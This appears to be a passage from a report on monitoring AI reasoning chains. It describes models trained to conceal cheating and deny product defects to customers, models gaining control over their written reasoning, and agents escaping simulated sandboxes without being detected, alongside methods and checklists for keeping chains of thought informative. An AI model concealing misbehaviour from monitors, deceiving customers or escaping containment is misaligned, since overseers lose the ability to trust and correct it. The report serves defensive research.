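Models can also learn concealment without reward from a monitor. The same researchers reproduced an experiment in which GPT-OSS-120B learned from synthetic documents. The documents taught the model to conceal product defects, then described a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and a threat to shut the model down if the monitor found any sign of concealment. They contained no examples of disguised reasoning. After this training, the model denied the defect in 55.6% of customer conversations about a faulty product, and the monitor caught only 39.5% of those denials. Both models were deliberately built to conceal,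 so the results show that training can produce concealment but not how often it happens in commercial models.

Developers can also apply such pressure by mistake. OpenAI found that it had graded some models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning without intending to, and concluded that this was unlikely to have affected monitorability much. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the reviewer would otherwise have had about the incident. That is fairly reassuring about those models, but the incident also shows that developers need technical checks to enforce a policy against grading chains of thought.

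Process reward models create a harder conflict, because training with one means rewarding what the model writes at each step. In its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends research to preserve monitorability but accepts that training on the steps may turn out to be the better choice even if it makes the chain of thought less useful to monitors.

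### Services that hide or summarise the reasoning

Customers cannot monitor a chain of thought they never receive, however informative it is. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it decided not to show users the raw chain, giving competitive advantage and monitoring as two of its reasons. A chain that users can see has to be presentable, and training it to be presentable could make it less revealing. Hiding the chain may therefore keep it informative for the provider's own monitoring.

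A summary is a poor substitute for step-by-step monitoring. The five steps in the train example might be summarised as "Compared the two trains and prepared a booking". A monitor could flag that sentence, but it couldn't tell that the drift began at step 3, and the customer can't access the text that a rollback would have to delete. If the summary appears only after the agent has acted, the alarm also comes too late. Thresholds and baselines built on raw reasoning don't apply to summaries, and the provider can change the summarising model at any time.

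A customer can measure how much the summary leaves out by running tasks in which the model is known to take a step it wasn't assigned, and counting how often the summary mentions that step. To catch drift in live use, the customer has to check tool calls and final answers, or rely on alarms from a monitor that the provider runs on the full chain of reasoning.

### The case for continuing to read the chain

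*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and other organisations, calls this kind of monitoring imperfect but promising and recommends using it alongside other safety methods. The researchers thought monitorability might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

Written reasoning can still help a monitor a great deal when it contains relevant information. In one of the tests of unwritten reasoning, Astra acted as the monitor and looked for sabotage in 263 records of agents at work. At a 1.5% false alarm rate, it caught 99% of the sabotage when it could read the agents' reasoning and actions, and 54% when it could read only their actions. GPT-5.5 did about equally well. The gap would be smaller for agents that left the sabotage out of their reasoning.

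#### Control over the reasoning text

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a benchmark problem with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. The 13 models tested followed the instruction between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Their chains of thought often mentioned the failure, but the models still didn't comply.

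Larger models had somewhat more control over their written reasoning, but control fell when models reasoned for longer. It also fell more than tenfold in a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, during reinforcement learning. Telling models that a monitor was reading their reasoning raised their control only slightly. OpenAI concluded that such control was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at that time.

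That conclusion no longer held about six months later. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the model followed such instructions in 60.9% of chains between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% of chains of that length, and GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. According to the November study, reinforcement learning can also increase control, as can training on text written by other models, whereas the one trend reported in March was that control decreased with more reinforcement learning. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, since the March trend came from a single small model trained on mathematics. But it is no longer safe to assume that more reinforcement learning will keep the chain hard for a model to control.

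AISI's tests also found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI explicitly told the models to do this, so the tests don't show how often they would do it unprompted. This ability matters less if models rarely use it, but it weakens any safety argument that relies on models being unable to control their reasoning.

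#### Limits of watching only the actions

If a model's written reasoning becomes less informative, a monitor can check its actions instead. AISI tested this by having a monitor check the actions, but not the reasoning, of models trying to escape a simulated sandbox, which restricts what they can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with 32% for an unnamed newer model and less than 15% for earlier models.

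The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try to escape, so successful, undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. The result is a reason not to rely on monitoring actions alone, but it can't be used to estimate how often the released model would escape.

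### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Anwar and colleagues propose an extra stage of training to make chains of thought more informative. The training uses mutual information, which here measures how much adding the chain to the prompt improves predictions of the model's output.

For each prompt x, the model writes n chains z₁ to zₙ, each followed by an output. The reward for chain zᵢ and its output oᵢ is

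rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))],

where π is the probability that the model gives to the output and |oᵢ| is the output's length in tokens. The bracket compares how likely the output is after its own chain with how likely it is, on average, after all the chains written for the same prompt.

Suppose the travel agent writes four chains, one of which leads to a purchase. If the purchase has a probability of 0.9 after that chain and 0.1 after each of the other three, the average is 0.3 and the bracket is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.10. If the purchase is equally likely after all four chains, the bracket is zero, because reading the right chain doesn't help predict the purchase.

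Training uses no monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy a particular one. It could still earn a high reward by giving ordinary phrases private meanings that predict the output but that a human reader could not recognise. To discourage this, a second term penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain. The method also caps the reward for the most informative chains, so training concentrates on the least informative ones.

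However, the method gives the model little incentive to be open about something it always does. If the agent would buy a seat after every chain it writes, the chains can't improve the prediction, so the reward is zero whether or not they mention the purchase.

#### Repairing degraded models

These are the results for the two concealing models described earlier. "Misbehaviour" is cheating on the tests for the first model and denying a product's defect for the second:

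| Model | Misbehaviour before (%) | Misbehaviour after (%) | Caught before (%) | Caught after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained against a monitor | 86.3 | 26.6 | 1.4 | 37.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trained on documents | 55.6 | 24.5 | 39.5 | 93.1 |

Multiplying the columns gives the rates of undetected behavior, which fell from about 85% of solutions to 17% for cheating and from about 34% of conversations to under 2% for denials. False alarms on the first model's other solutions rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Longer chains explain little of the gain. A comparison model rewarded only for writing more produced chains of about the same length, and the monitor caught 3.9% of its cheating.

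Much of the improvement came from better behaviour rather than more open accounts of bad behaviour. The share of programs that worked rose from 11.2% to 48.6%, mainly because the model wrote the kind of reasoning chains that had already led to correct code. Neither model fully recovered, since the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating and GPT-OSS-120B still denied defects more often than the original version, which had done so in only 0.7% of conversations.

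In a third test, the researchers first trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter chains. A language model then rated the chains from 0 to 4 for completeness and readability. On a set of difficult science questions, the average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens, but on competition mathematics it recovered only 24% of the loss. Rewarding length worked about as well in this test, and much of the recovery may therefore come from writing more.

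#### Improving ordinary models

Anwar and colleagues also applied the method to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, whose reasoning nobody had deliberately damaged. A prompted language model and a probe tried to predict from partial chains whether the answer would be safe. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on safe and unsafe cases, where 50% is chance:

| Benchmark | Text monitor before (%) | After (%) | Probe before (%) | After (%) |
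|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 63.8 | 74.6 | 71.4 | 80.2 |
| StrongReject | 68.1 | 73.4 | 74.1 | 77.1 |
| SORRY-Bench | 64.5 | 69.8 | 68.5 | 73.6 |

Both monitors improved on all three benchmarks, even though the chains became slightly shorter. One reason is that fewer partial chains contained a plan to comply with a harmful request that the model then didn't carry out, which would have misled a monitor. However, on StrongReject, the text monitor's F1 for whichever class it judged worse fell from 57.7% to 53.9%.

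There is weaker evidence that the chains came to influence the answers more. On a set of ethical questions, the share of chains with at least one passage that clearly changed the probability of the answer rose from 15% to 18%. When the prompt favoured one answer, the share rose from 24% to 32%. The confidence intervals overlap widely in both cases.

The results are a good reason to try this training on larger models. The researchers haven't shown that the gains persist after further training or when a model tries to evade monitoring. They also haven't extended the method to agents that take many steps, where sampling and scoring alternative continuations would take much more computation.

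### Consequences for step monitors

Hidden states can contain information that the model's text leaves out, so checking them is the most direct way to monitor unwritten reasoning. However, the methods that Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested missed most cases where the reasoning looked safe but the answer was harmful.

Probes may also depend on the quality of the text. In the tests on ordinary models, the probe and the text monitor both improved when the chains became more informative, so a probe could well get worse as the chains do. A model that writes less also gives the monitor fewer points at which to take readings. The monitor should therefore read the hidden states during the answer and any tool call, as well as at the end of each reasoning step. Developers should avoid training the model to lower the probe's score, since that could teach it to hide drift from the probe too.

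#### Why a baseline ages

A model update can upset a monitor just by changing the length of the chains. The training for shorter chains cut GPT-OSS-120B's average on the science questions from 71 sentences to 24. If a monitor checks every sentence with the same independent 1% error rate as in the earlier 40-step example, the chance of a false alarm in an acceptable chain falls from

1 − 0.99⁷¹ ≈ 51% to 1 − 0.99²⁴ ≈ 21%.

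An operator would see far fewer alarms and might wrongly conclude that the new version drifts less, when the drop comes from its shorter reasoning. If the old threshold was calibrated on each chain's highest score, it becomes too lenient and misses more drift, because shorter chains produce lower maxima. A distance measure might instead raise false alarms, because terse sentences can be far from a reference built on longer ones.

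#### What to retest after an update

Recalculating the thresholds isn't enough, because the new chains may contain less information. After each update, an operator should:

1. Run the monitored tasks with the written reasoning turned off or kept to a minimum. If the model can still do them, drift on those tasks need not appear in the text.
2. Measure control over the chain with CoT-Control, and compare it with the previous version on chains of similar length.
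3. Repeat OpenAI's intervention tests with planted hints. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of the datasets for this, with code for the combined score and a filter that makes the estimates less noisy.
4. Run tasks with known drift, including unassigned work, and score three monitors separately: one that reads the reasoning, one that reads the actions and one that reads both.
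5. Collect new acceptable chains, compare their length with the old ones, and rebuild the baseline, probes and thresholds from them.
6. Ask the provider whether any training reward depended on the chain of thought, whether the architecture allows more computation between tokens, and whether the summaries have changed.

The provider's answers to the last item are hard to verify from outside. Redwood Research proposes that independent evaluators report on the "opaque serial depth" of the most capable models, including those used only inside the companies. This term means how much step-by-step computation a model can do without writing it down. According to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the EU's code of practice already calls for the monitorability reports requested in the 2025 paper to be filed with the AI Office.

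Running the unchanged monitor on stored chains from the old version of the model also helps. If it still detects the drift in those but misses similar drift in the new ones, the new chains either contain less evidence of drift or express it in a form the monitor can't detect. Having a person read some of the missed chains should show which. If the evidence is there, a better monitor can recover it. Otherwise, the operator has to rely on hidden states and tool calls, and require a person's approval for more of the agent's actions.
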